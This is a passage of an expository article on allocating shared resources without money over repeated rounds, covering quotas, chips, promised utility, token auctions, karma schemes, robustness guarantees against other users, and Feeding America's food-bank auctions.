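Here c is a positive constant. With T = 10,000 rounds, 1/√T is 0.01 and 1/T is 0.0001, so two designers with equally patient users can face very different losses.

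The difference comes from how much total value the designer must give up to keep users honest. A user who gave way earlier needs some future reward, and the designer does best to give it in rounds where two users have nearly equal values, because who gets the resource then has little effect on the total. In the two-user example, the values are equal in half of all rounds. The designer can give the rewards in those rounds without reducing the total, so the example belongs in the last row. If user 1's value is instead 1 or 5 and user 2's is 2 or 6, the values are never equal, and every departure from the first-best allocation reduces the total by at least 1. The loss then shrinks only like 1/√T.

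Discounted games and games with a fixed end can also give different results. With frequent ties, the loss under discounting becomes exponentially small as users grow more patient, but over T rounds it cannot shrink faster than 1/T. This is because near a known last round, too few rounds remain for the designer to reward or penalize anyone.

### Sharing schemes that do use the theory

Researchers have successfully adapted repeated-game methods to resource sharing where the payoffs are known and only the actions are hard to see. In *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013), van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame study players who each most prefer to use a resource alone. Any joint use lowers the total payoff, so efficient play gives exactly one player access at a time. The players do not see who else used the resource, only a public signal, good or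 bad. Using the resource out of turn makes a bad signal more likely.

The designer also chooses how accurately to monitor the players and what to announce. A contest organizer, for example, might prefer not to reveal the winner's name. Two possible signals are enough, even if players have infinitely many actions, whereas the 1994 folk theorem requires many more signals when players have many actions. Van der Schaar and colleagues also calculate how patient the players must be, which the folk theorem does not specify. With two players, patience beyond a certain threshold makes no additional efficient payoffs possible. Each player can then use an explicit algorithm to work out what to do next from the public record.

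The scheme works because everyone knows what access is worth to each player. In the two-user example, it could stop the users from interfering with each other, but taking turns regardless of current needs would still average only 3 per round.

Xiao and van der Schaar (2013), in *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring*, design ratings for websites on which strangers exchange services. Each user is sometimes a client and sometimes a provider, and providing good service takes effort. The platform gives every user a rating of 0 or 1 and updates it from the client's report, which may be wrong by accident. Earlier rating systems always gave the same punishment in the same circumstances. Because errors keep giving low ratings to users who did nothing wrong, such systems fall short of the social optimum by a fixed amount, however patient the users are.

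Xiao and van der Schaar make the punishment depend on the history of ratings across the platform, so that it occurs only as often as needed to sustain honest effort. As users become more patient, punishments become rarer and the loss approaches zero. Low-rated users also receive worse service than high-rated ones, which moves payoff between users instead of lowering it for everyone. In each round, the platform uses a short calculation to choose which of three patterns of behaviour to recommend.

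This design depends on clients who can judge the service, however imperfectly, and who report it honestly. In Guo and Hörner's model, nobody learns what the good was worth to the agent, even afterwards, so there is nothing to rate. They note that some applications produce evidence later. A firm may discover how productive a worker is after hiring them, and a hospital may find out whether a patient's call was urgent if no nurse responds. In a related model by Jin Li, Niko Matouschek and Michael Powell, better evidence of this kind improves the outcome.

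## Quotas and promised future service

A designer can't tell a user who values the resource at 1 but reports 5 from one who really values it at 5, but can limit how often anyone reports 5. Robert Townsend applied this idea to risk sharing in 1982, by letting a person with an uncertain income claim a bad year only a fixed number of times. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) generalized it in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. The designer links many similar decisions and requires the frequencies of each person's reports across all of them to match the known probabilities.

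### A quota for a hundred rounds

In the two-user example, a value of 5 comes up half the time, so in a batch of 100 rounds each user must report 5 exactly 50 times. As before, the higher report wins. Suppose both users know their 100 values in advance and submit all their reports together.

Each user now chooses only the rounds in which to make the 50 reports of 5. As in a single round, reporting 5 instead of 1 is worth 2.5 when the value is 5 and 0.5 when it is 1. Moving a report of 5 from a round where the value is 5 to one where it is 1 loses 2, so users do best by reporting as honestly as the quota allows.

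Complete honesty is usually impossible. A user has 50 valuable rounds on average, but the actual number is typically about 4 higher or lower. With 54 valuable rounds, the user has to report a value of 1 in four of them, and with 46, the user has four reports of 5 left over for rounds worth 1. A false report lowers the two users' total by 1 on average. Half the time it makes no difference to the total, and otherwise a coin toss decides a round that would have gone to the user with a value of 5.

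| Rounds in the batch | False reports per user | Share of rounds | Total payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 3.50 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 12% | 3.75 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.0% | 3.92 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 1.3% | 3.97 |
| 10,000 | 39.9 | 0.4% | 3.99 |

The share of false reports falls like 1 over the square root of the number of rounds. Without the quota the total is 3, and the first-best allocation gives 4, so a batch of two rounds closes half the gap. In the 2004 version of their paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein find a similar gain for two people who vote on two issues and care strongly about some issues and mildly about others. Requiring each person to mark exactly one issue as the more important halves the chance of a wrong decision compared with separate votes.

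The quota also protects each user from the other. The other user must place exactly 50 reports of 5 without knowing which rounds the first user values, so an honest user averages 1.96 per round whatever the other does. Each user therefore gets at least 1.96 in any equilibrium, and since their combined payoff cannot exceed 4, neither can get more than 2.04. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, for any Pareto-efficient rule and any number of people, everyone's payoff in every equilibrium approaches the target as the batch grows.

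With three or more users, two could coordinate their reports, for example by never reporting 5 in the same round. The mechanism therefore checks whether the reports of any group look independent of everyone else's, and replaces suspicious reports with random ones. The method also works when users learn their values one round at a time, provided they are patient, although they then run out of one kind of report near the end of the batch. Someone with unusually bad luck may prefer to leave, and the designer can allow this if they must leave the whole batch. Users who could opt out of single rounds might lie in some rounds and then withdraw from the ones that went badly.

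Efficiency matters because a quota cannot detect a user who swaps values, reporting 5 for every 1 and 1 for every 5. The user does not gain from this in the example, but might under an inefficient rule. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, show that a quota can enforce a rule exactly when no user gains on average by relabelling values in this way. The rules that meet this condition are exactly those that a designer could enforce in a single round with payments.

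With more than two possible values, users may lie more often than the quota forces them to. In an example from *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022), a user must report needs A, B and C once each over three rounds, but actually needs A, A and B. Reporting A, C, B would take one lie. If C is useless to someone who needs A, the user prefers to report A, B, C, which takes two. With m possible values, there can be up to m − 1 times as many lies as necessary. The 2007 paper overlooked this, but its theorem still holds because the share of lies shrinks to zero.

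### When the odds are wrong

How well a quota works depends on how accurately its designer estimates how often people have urgent needs. Ball and Kattwinkel consider a doctor who wants to prescribe painkillers too freely and must keep to a quota. With 100 patients and a correct quota, at most five patients on average get the wrong treatment. If the quota understates the need by one percentage point, less than 2 per cent of a large group of patients get the wrong treatment.

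The error from a wrong quota does not shrink as the batch grows. Suppose one of the two users has a value of 5 in 60 per cent of rounds but still gets a quota of 50 per cent. In 10 per cent of all rounds, that user must report 1 when the value is 5. The first-best total is now 4.2 per round, and the total under the quota is 4.1. A user with a value of 5 in only 40 per cent of rounds wastes the spare reports of 5 on rounds worth 1.

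Two obvious remedies fail. If the designer allows any frequency between 45 and 55 per cent, users who rarely need the resource still report 5 in 55 per cent of rounds. If the designer spends some early rounds estimating each user's odds, users exaggerate in those rounds to get a larger quota later. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, with a single user, no way of linking decisions can achieve the same rule for every set of odds near the designer's estimate, unless the rule always gives the user what they like best. A price would work, because at any price between 1 and 5 the user buys exactly when the value is 5, however often that happens. Without prices, a quota gives the best possible guarantee against a wrong estimate.

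Quotas depend much less on what users believe about one another. In ordinary voting, someone who expects a colleague to lean right has a reason to compensate by voting further left than they want. If each voter has a fixed number of votes for left, centre and right, this reason disappears, because the colleague's votes must balance over all the issues.

Another approach lets users report their own odds at the start. In *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025), each honest user is guaranteed a payoff that depends on the reported odds, even if all the others collude. The allocation changes with those odds, so this does not contradict Ball and Kattwinkel's theorem about a single fixed rule. One example has three users, each with an average value of 8. In the long run, the user whose value varies most, between 2 and 14, is guaranteed about 3.67 per round, and the user whose value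 is always 8 is guaranteed 2.67. The first user's guarantee is still about 0.95 per round below the long-run figure after 10,000 rounds and 0.14 below it after a million, although the paper conjectures that a better design would greatly reduce this shortfall.

### Statistical tests without a designer

Counting reports is too weak a test of honesty when needs persist. Suppose a user's value stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. Over 400 rounds, honest reports switch between 1 and 5 about 40 times, with a standard deviation of 6. A user who alternated between the two would fill a quota of 200 exactly, but would switch 399 times.

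Escobar and Toikka's mechanism, which reaches efficiency when each player's private state follows a Markov chain, therefore tests the whole pattern of reports. It rejects any history that an honest player would be very unlikely to produce. The test must allow for chance, so some small lies pass, but the allowance needed becomes a smaller share of the rounds as the record grows. A player could still invent a false history with the right statistics, as the adviser to the saver could, but would not benefit because the target is efficient.

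Escobar and Toikka then show that players can reach nearly the same payoffs when nobody runs the mechanism and each player controls their own actions. All players hear the same reports, so each can apply the same test and see whether the others act as the reports require. In the two-user example, if a user reported 1 and took the resource from a user who reported 5, the other user would see the breach at once. Jain's lawmaker also applies such a test without a designer, capping the number of times the think tank can recommend each reform.

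Ball and Kattwinkel note that the proof bounds the players' payoffs without solving for their strategies, so it does not determine which decisions they end up making. After certain unlikely histories, the proof establishes the strategies only by a fixed-point argument, which shows that they exist without constructing them.

### Chips and penalty cards

In *Efficient Cooperation in Simple Strategies*, Wojciech Olszewski and Mikhail Safronov looked for strategies that people might actually follow. Two players trade favours by passing chips back and forth. In each round a player may privately receive a dollar, which would be worth γ > 1 dollars to the other player. The player is supposed to pass it on in exchange for a chip. A player who already holds every chip keeps the dollar, so a player who has run out of chips gets no favours until they do one.

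Passing on the dollar pays because of what the chip will be worth. If there are 2n chips in all and the players are very patient, a player's kth chip is worth

[(2n − k + 1)γ + k] / (2n + 1),

which is always between 1 and γ. At some point the extra chip either gets the player a favour worth γ that they would otherwise have missed, or leaves them holding every chip, so that they can keep a dollar. With four chips in all and γ = 2, the third chip is worth 1.4, so it is worth giving up a dollar for.

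A favour goes undone only when one player holds all the chips, which happens less often when there are more of them. But more chips also make a player's last chip worth barely more than a dollar, and an impatient player will not give up a dollar today for that. The number of chips must therefore suit the players' patience, and the outcome becomes fully efficient only in the limit.

Olszewski and Safronov adapt the scheme to repeated auctions, and their version fits the two-user example. The winner of each round gives the loser a chip, and a user without chips has to let the other win. With 20 chips in all, one of the users is out of chips in one round out of 20. In those rounds the allocation ignores the values, so the total averages 3.95 per round. A user who wins ends the round with two fewer chips than if they had lost. For very patient users, those two chips are together worth between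 2 and 4, so a user with a value of 1 prefers to lose, a user with a value of 5 prefers to win, and both report honestly. If someone takes the resource out of turn, cooperation ends.

Chips work this well only in symmetric games with two players and two possible values. In an asymmetric game, a favour must earn a chip with probability less than one, and with more than two values even this may not be enough.

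Olszewski and Safronov (2015), in *Penalty-card strategies in repeated games*, describe a scheme for any number of players, with rules borrowed from sport.

1. A player whose action leaves the others with a low expected payoff may get a penalty card. A single card has no immediate effect.
2. A player who reaches the limit goes on suspension and must act in the other players' interest for some number of rounds.
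3. If anyone takes an action that the rules never prescribe, cooperation ends for good.

The chance of getting a card, or of having one cancelled, depends on how much a report harms the other users. In the two-user example, reporting 5 instead of 1 lowers the other user's expected payoff by 1.5, so the cards should lower the reporting user's future payoff by the same amount. That deters a user with a value of 1 from reporting 5, but not a user with a value of 5. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet used the same calculation in 1979 to set payments in money.

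If needs persist, a report also affects what the others expect later, and the card rules must reflect that effect. As players become more patient, the limit on cards can rise, so suspensions become rarer and the outcome approaches the efficient one. The scheme requires that every player prefers being active to being suspended, and that players can revert to a bad equilibrium when cooperation ends.

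### Promised utility

A chip stands for a future benefit that one player owes another. Economists have a more precise way to track these debts, which Blanchard and Jaillet use to build their mechanisms. For each user, the designer records a *promised utility*, the average payoff per round that the user can expect from now on. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the designer starts by promising each of the two users 2 per round, or very slightly less.

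1. *What is owed.* The promise must equal 1 per cent of the user's expected payoff in this round plus 99 per cent of the expected promise for the next round.
2. *How a report changes it.* If one user reports 5 and the other 1, the first gets the resource and 1.5 of future payoff moves to the second. Spread over all later rounds, this is about 0.015 per round, so the promises change from 2 and 2 to 1.985 and 2.015. If the reports are equal, the promises stay the same.
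3. *Why honesty pays.* Whatever the other user reports, reporting 5 instead of 1 lowers a user's future payoff by 1.5, which again deters only a user with a value of 1.
4. *How the designer pays.* When the two values are equal, the choice does not affect the total, so the user who is owed 2.015 wins these ties 51 per cent of the time and the other wins 49 per cent.

The designer can promise only what it can deliver. In this example, ties alone can deliver any promise from 1.25, for a user who loses every tie, to 2.75, for a user who wins every tie. The promises reach these limits only after one user has won about fifty more untied rounds than the other. This takes around 5,000 rounds on average, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the rounds after that point carry only about 0.01 per cent of the total weight. Near the limits the designer has to give up some efficiency, so the initial promises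 must be slightly below 2.

Unlike a quota, this method never forces a user to lie because of an unusual run of values. But it requires a designer who will keep the promises, whereas Olszewski and Safronov's players honour their chips and cards because they would be worse off if cooperation broke down.

In Guo and Hörner's model, a principal who supplies one agent with a good promises the agent the right to claim it in a certain number of consecutive rounds, with no questions asked. The principal can always keep this promise. In the long run, the agent's entitlement either runs out or becomes permanent. Ball and Kattwinkel observe that, because the agent's need persists from round to round, a simple quota adjusted for discounting would do worse than this mechanism unless the agent is very patient.

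Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun applied promised utility to several competing users in 2019. For two users whose values cover a continuous range, the loss under their mechanism is of order 1 − δ, which is smaller than under quotas.

### What honesty costs the group

Blanchard and Jaillet explain why the loss depends so much on the users' values. They consider the set of payoff combinations that the designer could deliver if the values were known. The best combination lies on the edge of this set, and the shape of the edge near that point determines the loss.

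In a rough calculation, each report moves the promises by an amount of order 1 − δ, and most of the discounted weight falls on about the first 1/(1 − δ) rounds. The sum of random steps grows like the square root of their number, so the promises typically drift a distance d of order √(1 − δ) from the best point. At δ = 0.9999 this distance is about 0.01. The loss from this drift depends on the edge.

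| Users' values | Edge near the best point | Cost of drifting by d | Loss per round | At δ = 0.9999, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few possible values, no ties | Sharp corner | Like d | √(1 − δ) | 0.01 |
| Blanchard and Jaillet's intermediate example | Blunter corner | Like d^1.5 | (1 − δ)^0.75 | 0.001 |
| A continuous range with overlap | Smooth curve | Like d² | 1 − δ | 0.0001 |
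| Frequent exact ties | Flat stretch | None until the flat stretch ends | Exponentially small | Practically zero |

The loss in the first row is the worst possible, for any number of users and any bounded values. The loss shrinks at the faster rate of 1 − δ if each user's values overlap with those of at least one other user over some range. A university deciding which research groups should share a machine would therefore do better to combine groups whose needs overlap than to pair two groups when one's needs are always slightly more urgent than the other's.

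For a game of T rounds, Gorokh and colleagues reported in 2021 that an artificial currency could keep the loss of total payoff to order 1/T, even when users have only a few possible values. Users could still gain by lying, though, by an amount of order √(log T/T). Blanchard and Jaillet show that if honesty has to be exactly optimal, the loss for such values is generally of order 1/√T, so the designer has to accept either some incentive to lie or a larger loss.

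An earlier mechanism by Guo, Conitzer and Reeves (2009) guarantees at least 75 per cent of the first-best total if the users are patient enough. Blanchard and Jaillet point out that its total may stay a fixed distance below the first best, however patient the users are. In the two-user example, the guaranteed total is 75 per cent of 4, or 3, which a lottery achieves without any reports. The guarantee is more useful when urgent needs are rare. If each of two users values the resource at 10 in one round out of ten and at 0 otherwise, the first-best total is 1.9 per round and a lottery gives 1, or 53 per cent. The guaranteed total is then about 1.43.

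## Token budgets and worst-case guarantees

A designer who tracks promised utilities must recalculate what each user is owed after every report. Tokens leave most of that work to the users. Each user gets a budget of tokens that buy nothing outside the scheme, bids some of them in each round, and pays after winning. A user who bids high on an ordinary day has less left for an urgent one, which discourages exaggeration even though nobody else can tell whether a high bid reflects a real need. Unlike a quota, tokens let users decide for themselves how often to claim an urgent need.

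### Turning a money auction into a token auction

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2021), in *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, give two general ways to convert a one-round mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses tokens. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) describes a template for such conversions:

1. Give each user a budget of tokens at the start.
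2. In every round, run the money mechanism on the users' reports and charge its payments in tokens.
3. Once a user's budget no longer covers the largest possible payment, treat all of that user's later reports as zero.

The two users value the resource at 1 or 5 with equal probability. If the money mechanism is an auction in which the winner pays the other user's report, an honest user wins against a lower report a quarter of the time and pays 1. The user also wins half of the ties, paying 5 if both values are 5 and 1 if both are 1. The average payment is 0.25 + 0.625 + 0.125 = 1 per round, so for 100 rounds the designer gives each user about 100 tokens. A user who always reported 5 would pay 1.75 per round and run out after about 57 rounds, with a total payoff of about 129, compared with 200 for an honest user.

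The designer needs to know the probabilities of each user's values to set these budgets. If one user's value were 5 in 80 per cent of rounds, that user would spend 1.45 tokens per round when honest, and 100 tokens would last only 69 rounds. *From Monetary to Non-Monetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (2017), an earlier version of the same work, shows that samples of the users' values are enough and that the conversion takes about twice as much computation as the money mechanism. The loss of total payoff and the gain from lying both shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

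These results assume that everyone plays the equilibrium. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, point out that such conversions guarantee nothing to a user whose rivals deviate from it.

### Fair share and ideal utility

Without money there is also no common unit in which to add up different users' payoffs. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019), in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, therefore compare each user's payoff only with what that same user could hope for. In the version for a single resource, each user has a *fair share* α, the fraction of rounds to which they are entitled, and the shares add up to one. The *ideal utility* is the most the user could earn per round by receiving the resource in only that fraction of rounds:

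v* = max over ρ of E[Vρ(V)], subject to E[ρ(V)] ≤ α,

where V is the user's value and ρ(V) is the probability of getting the resource at that value. In other words, the user picks their favourite rounds until the share runs out.

Suppose ten labs have equal shares of a telescope for 1,000 nights. Each lab needs it on a random tenth of the nights and gains 1 for each of those nights it gets. Ideally, a lab would get all 100 of its nights, but the labs' nights overlap. The probability that no lab needs the telescope on a given night is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the labs can use only about 651 nights in total, or 65 each. With n labs that each need the telescope on 1/n of the nights, each lab can get on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of its ideal, which falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as n grows. Therefore, no scheme can promise every user more than about 63 per cent of ideal utility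 in general, even if the designer sees everyone's needs.

A scheme is called β-robust for a user if some strategy earns that user at least β times their ideal utility, whatever the others do. How useful this guarantee is depends on how rare the needs are. A lottery would give each lab a tenth of its ideal utility, so a guarantee of one half is a large improvement. In the example with values of 1 and 5, ideal utility is 2.5 per round, and half of that is 1.25, less than the 1.5 each user gets from a lottery.

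### All the others as one opponent

In the simplest scheme, each lab starts with 100 tokens, one for every night of its share. Every night the labs bid, and the highest bidder gets the telescope and pays its own bid. Spent tokens leave the game.

Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, study what one lab can guarantee by replacing the other nine with a single opponent who holds their 900 tokens and wants only to keep the lab's payoff low. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum. The replacement is exact because only the highest rival bid matters to the lab, and a rival that wins pays that bid. Csóka notes that it would fail if winners paid the second-highest bid. If two rivals both outbid the lab, the winner would then pay the other rival's bid instead of the lab's lower one, so a single opponent could block the lab with fewer tokens.

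The guarantee against any opponent is the one classical idea from Aumann and Maschler's theory that still applies here. It is useful even though real labs aren't trying to hurt each other. As with quotas, a lab with a strategy that guarantees it 50 nights against the worst opponent gets at least 50 nights in every equilibrium, so the designer doesn't need to know which equilibrium the labs will reach. The lab also doesn't need a theory of how its rivals behave. Blackwell's approachability theorem gave player 2 the same kind of protection.

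Concavification and splitting aren't used here, because a lab whose needs are independent from night to night has no lasting secret to hide. The lab's private information still helps it, since the opponent has to spend tokens without knowing which nights matter to the lab.

Lin and colleagues also show that, under any mechanism, the hardest case is a user who either needs the resource or does not, and needs it in exactly a fraction α of rounds. A user with more varied values can treat the best fraction α of rounds as needs and the rest as worthless, and obtain the same fraction of ideal utility as that user.

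### Why fixed bids fail

If the lab bids the same number of tokens whenever it needs the telescope, the opponent can bid slightly more every night until its 900 tokens run out. The lab then gets the telescope on its remaining nights, as long as its own 100 tokens last.

| Lab's fixed bid | Nights the opponent can block | Lab's nights left open | Wins the lab can afford | Nights guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
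| 1 | 900 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 600 | 40 | 67 | 40 |
| 2 | 450 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 70 | 33 | 33 |

Other users need few tokens to block a low bid, while a high bid uses up the lab's own budget. The best fixed bid here is 1.9, which guarantees 53 nights. For users with smaller shares, the best bid approaches 2 and the guarantee approaches one half of ideal utility. Gorokh and colleagues established this level in 2019 for a more general market with several items per round. Siddhartha Banerjee, Giannis Fikioris and Éva Tardos later found a simple proof based on the fact that if nobody can win with a bid below 2, the other users have enough tokens to block at most half of all rounds.

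### Random bids

The opponent can block a fixed bid efficiently because it knows exactly how much to bid. Lin and colleagues instead have the user draw each bid uniformly at random between 0 and an upper limit L.

1. If the opponent bids x tokens every round, with x at least 1, its budget lasts for a fraction 1/x of the rounds.
2. During that time the user's random bid falls below x with probability x/L.
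3. The user therefore loses (1/x) × (x/L) = 1/L of the rounds they need, whatever x is.

With a higher L, the user loses fewer rounds but needs more tokens to win. The user has one token for each round of need and spends L/2 − x/(2L) per need on average, which is largest when x is 1. Setting this maximum equal to one token gives L² − 2L − 1 = 0, so L = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The guarantee is 1 − 1/L = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Lin and colleagues prove that an opponent who varies the bids over time can gain only an amount of order √(log T/T), where T is the number of rounds.

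When every user follows the same strategy, random bids do even better. In simulations of 100,000 rounds with 2 to 30 users, users who all bid randomly got close to the full 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of ideal utility, while users who all bid 2 got one half.

A user with a small share who draws every bid from the same distribution cannot guarantee more than 0.6. The user must bid high often enough to resist blocking, and the opponent can then choose its own bid so that the user's wins use too many tokens. Even a user who adapts the bids over time cannot get past about 1 − 1/e. Lin and colleagues prove this by constructing a random bidding plan for the opponent that holds any such user to that level without running out of tokens.

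### Asking instead of bidding

Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, get past 0.6 by removing the choice of bid. Each user either asks for the resource or does not, and a fair draw picks the winner from those who asked. If k users asked, the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k + 1) tokens, which is 1.33 for a user who asked alone, 1.78 with one rival and 2 with two. The fraction k/(k + 1) is the average of the highest of k random bids between 0 and 1, so the rule keeps the prices of random bidding but leaves opponents less room to exploit them.

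A user who asks in their best α of rounds is guaranteed 5/8 of ideal utility. If the 8/3 in the price is replaced by a general number c, a user who never runs out of tokens gets at least 1 − 1/c, and one who does run out gets at least 5/(3c). Raising c improves the first bound and worsens the second, and both equal 5/8 at c = 8/3. A numerical search found no better price rule for this strategy.

### Guarantees that are also equilibria

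A strategy that protects against the worst opponent may be too cautious against ordinary ones. With the prices above, users who all ask in their best α of rounds finish with tokens to spare, so each would gain by asking more often. Raising the prices by about 2 per cent makes them spend their budgets exactly. The strategy is then an approximate equilibrium in which everyone gets at least 1 − 1/e of ideal utility, and the guarantee against any opponent falls only to 5/(3e), or about 0.61.

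The designer must also require everyone to request the resource a minimum number of times. Otherwise a user who rarely needs it could stay out, which raises the others' average payments until they run out of tokens, and then take the resource unopposed.

*Robust Equilibria* reaches a similar result with a different mechanism. Each token buys one request, whether or not the request succeeds, and the designer sets the chances of winning in advance for every possible group of requesters. A user with share α who requests the resource in the α fraction of rounds they value most gets at least half of their ideal utility, whatever the other users do. If all users do this, they are in equilibrium and each gets a fraction 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ) of ideal utility, which is 3/4 for two users with equal shares and never less than 1 − 1/e. No mechanism can promise every user a larger fraction. The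 result is not obvious, because Chido Onyeze and colleagues had shown that a popular simple rule, which gives the resource to whichever requester has won least so far, has no equilibrium in which users request whenever their value exceeds a fixed threshold.

### Reaching the ceiling

Unlike ideal utility, the *fair floor* accounts for other users wanting the resource too. For a user with a share of 1/n, it is what they would earn if all n users had the same odds and the resource always went to the user with the highest value. In the example with values of 1 and 5, it is half of 4, or 2 per round. For the labs it is 0.065 per night, or 65 nights in 1,000.

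The fair floor is the long-run payoff that the mechanism in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* guarantees to users who report their odds. No allocation rule could raise every user's payoff to more than 1.283 times the floor, so the floor is at least 0.78 of the best that all users could reach together. If the rule must also give each user exactly their share of the rounds, this fraction rises to 0.87.

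In September 2026, Csóka showed that the ordinary first-price token auction provides the same guarantee against any coalition, without any reports of odds. Unlike earlier strategies, the user's strategy depends on their current share of the remaining tokens, as well as their own odds and the number of rounds left. For a user with a small share and needs of 0 or 1, the first bids are random between 0 and about 2.4 tokens, much as before. Later bids scale with the number of tokens left per remaining round. If the user's share has halved, the top of the range falls to about 1.5 times that number, and if it has doubled, the top rises to about 4.4 times.

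A user who needs the resource in exactly a fraction α of rounds is guaranteed at least 1 − (1 − α)^(1/α) of their ideal utility. This fraction is always at least 1 − 1/e, and it matches the upper bound when n users have equal shares. Lin and colleagues showed that this is the hardest kind of user, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee holds for all users.

| Scheme | Fraction of ideal utility against any opponent | Is the strategy an equilibrium if all use it? |
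|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, fixed bid of 2 | 0.50 | No |
| First-price auction, random bids | 0.59 | No |
| Ask or not, price rising with demand | 0.625 | No |
| The same with prices 2 per cent higher | 0.61 | Yes, approximately |
| One token per request, preset odds | 0.50 | Yes, in the limit |
| First-price auction, bids that follow the budget | 0.63 | Not shown |
| Ceiling for any scheme | 0.63 | |

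In the example with values of 1 and 5, each user can now secure nearly 2 per round in a long game, so every equilibrium comes close to the first-best allocation, as it does with a quota. The loss over T rounds is of order log T if a user has finitely many possible values and at most of order √T for any bounded values.

The proof requires each user's values to be independent from round to round. If values persist, opponents can learn something about a user's future values from a high bid today, and the user faces a version of Aumann and Maschler's dilemma. Csóka notes that the calculation would have to track beliefs as well as budgets.

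### Karma

A budget for a fixed number of rounds suits a telescope season but not a road that people use indefinitely. On such a road, the designer would have to hand out new tokens from time to time, a user who overspent early would have to wait for them, and the best bid would depend on the date. In a *karma* scheme, the tokens that winners spend go back to the users, so the total never changes.

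The 2022 model of Elokda and colleagues pairs strangers at random, and nobody knows the opponent's token balance. The model describes the population by how many users hold each number of tokens at each level of urgency, rather than by each user's history. A *stationary Nash equilibrium* is a bidding rule that is best for each user given that distribution and that keeps the distribution the same from round to round. Elokda and colleagues prove that one always exists and compute examples numerically. The equilibria are highly efficient if users care enough about the future. The designer doesn't need to know the users' odds or keep individual records beyond a token balance.

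In a later article, Elokda and colleagues propose karma as a way to allocate public resources such as roads and electricity without money. They show that, under natural conditions, the equilibrium maximizes long-run *Nash welfare*, the product of the users' long-run payoffs, which adds a reason to consider the outcome fair. Doubling the scale on which one user measures payoffs doubles the product for every allocation and leaves the best allocation the same, so no one has to compare one person's urgency with another's.

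This analysis predicts how users behave in equilibrium but does not give a guarantee that holds against every opponent. The counting argument for one half does not carry over as it stands, because opponents who spend tokens to block a user get most of those tokens back.

### The karma experiment

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested such a scheme on 400 people recruited online, in 20 groups of 20. Each person started with 9 tokens and played 50 rounds against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. The higher bidder won and paid, and the group shared the payments equally, up to a limit of 18 tokens per person. In half the groups, winning was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability, as in the two-user example. In the other half, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. In some groups, people could bid any number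 of tokens; in others, they could bid only nothing or half their balance.

Perfect allocation would have raised scores by 33 per cent over random allocation in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. In equilibrium, users would achieve almost all of this gain. Nineteen of the 20 groups gained something, but the median gain was only 5 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second.

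The participants' main error was bidding too much when little was at stake. Those whose bids differed from the equilibrium bid by an average of about one token or less got almost the full gain, and those who were off by up to three still gained something in most groups. When Elokda and colleagues ranked the participants by result, every decile except the lowest did better than the same decile under random allocation. The lowest decile consisted largely of people who had stopped playing, for whom the computer bid zero. The two kinds of bidding gave similar results, so a simple choice of whether to bid may be enough in practice.

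In simulation, a quota did better than the participants did. Simulated players who were as honest as possible achieved about half of the possible gain even when the quota was wrong by a factor of two. But simulated players do not make mistakes, and a larger error in the quota could reduce the gain below what the participants achieved.

### Food banks

The best-known token scheme in use belongs to Feeding America, which distributes donated food to food banks across the United States. Until 2005 it ranked food banks by need and offered each load to the one at the top of the list. According to Altmann, an economist who has studied the system's bids, this worked badly because food banks already get different kinds of food from local donors and what they lack changes over time, so the central office could not know who needed a given truckload.

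Under the new "Choice System", food banks bid for loads with a currency called shares. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions take place twice a day and that the system redistributes the shares daily. Elokda and colleagues consider the Choice System a karma scheme in practice, and note that the organizers strongly preferred first-price auctions because they are simple and transparent.

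Several features help weaker bidders. According to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025), food banks in poorer areas get more shares, and small ones can borrow. The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?* adds that neighbouring food banks can bid together to save on transport. Within six months of the start, 97 per cent of food banks had won at least one load.

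Prendergast, who advised Feeding America on the design, found in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that food banks chose very different food from what the old system had sent them. Much of the benefit arose because some food banks preferred quality and others quantity. The supply of food also rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time of the change, although the timing does not prove that the auctions caused the rise. Altmann estimates from the bids that the Choice System was worth as much to food banks as 17.1 per cent more food under the old rules. This estimate depends on a model of how food banks bid, because nobody observes their needs directly.
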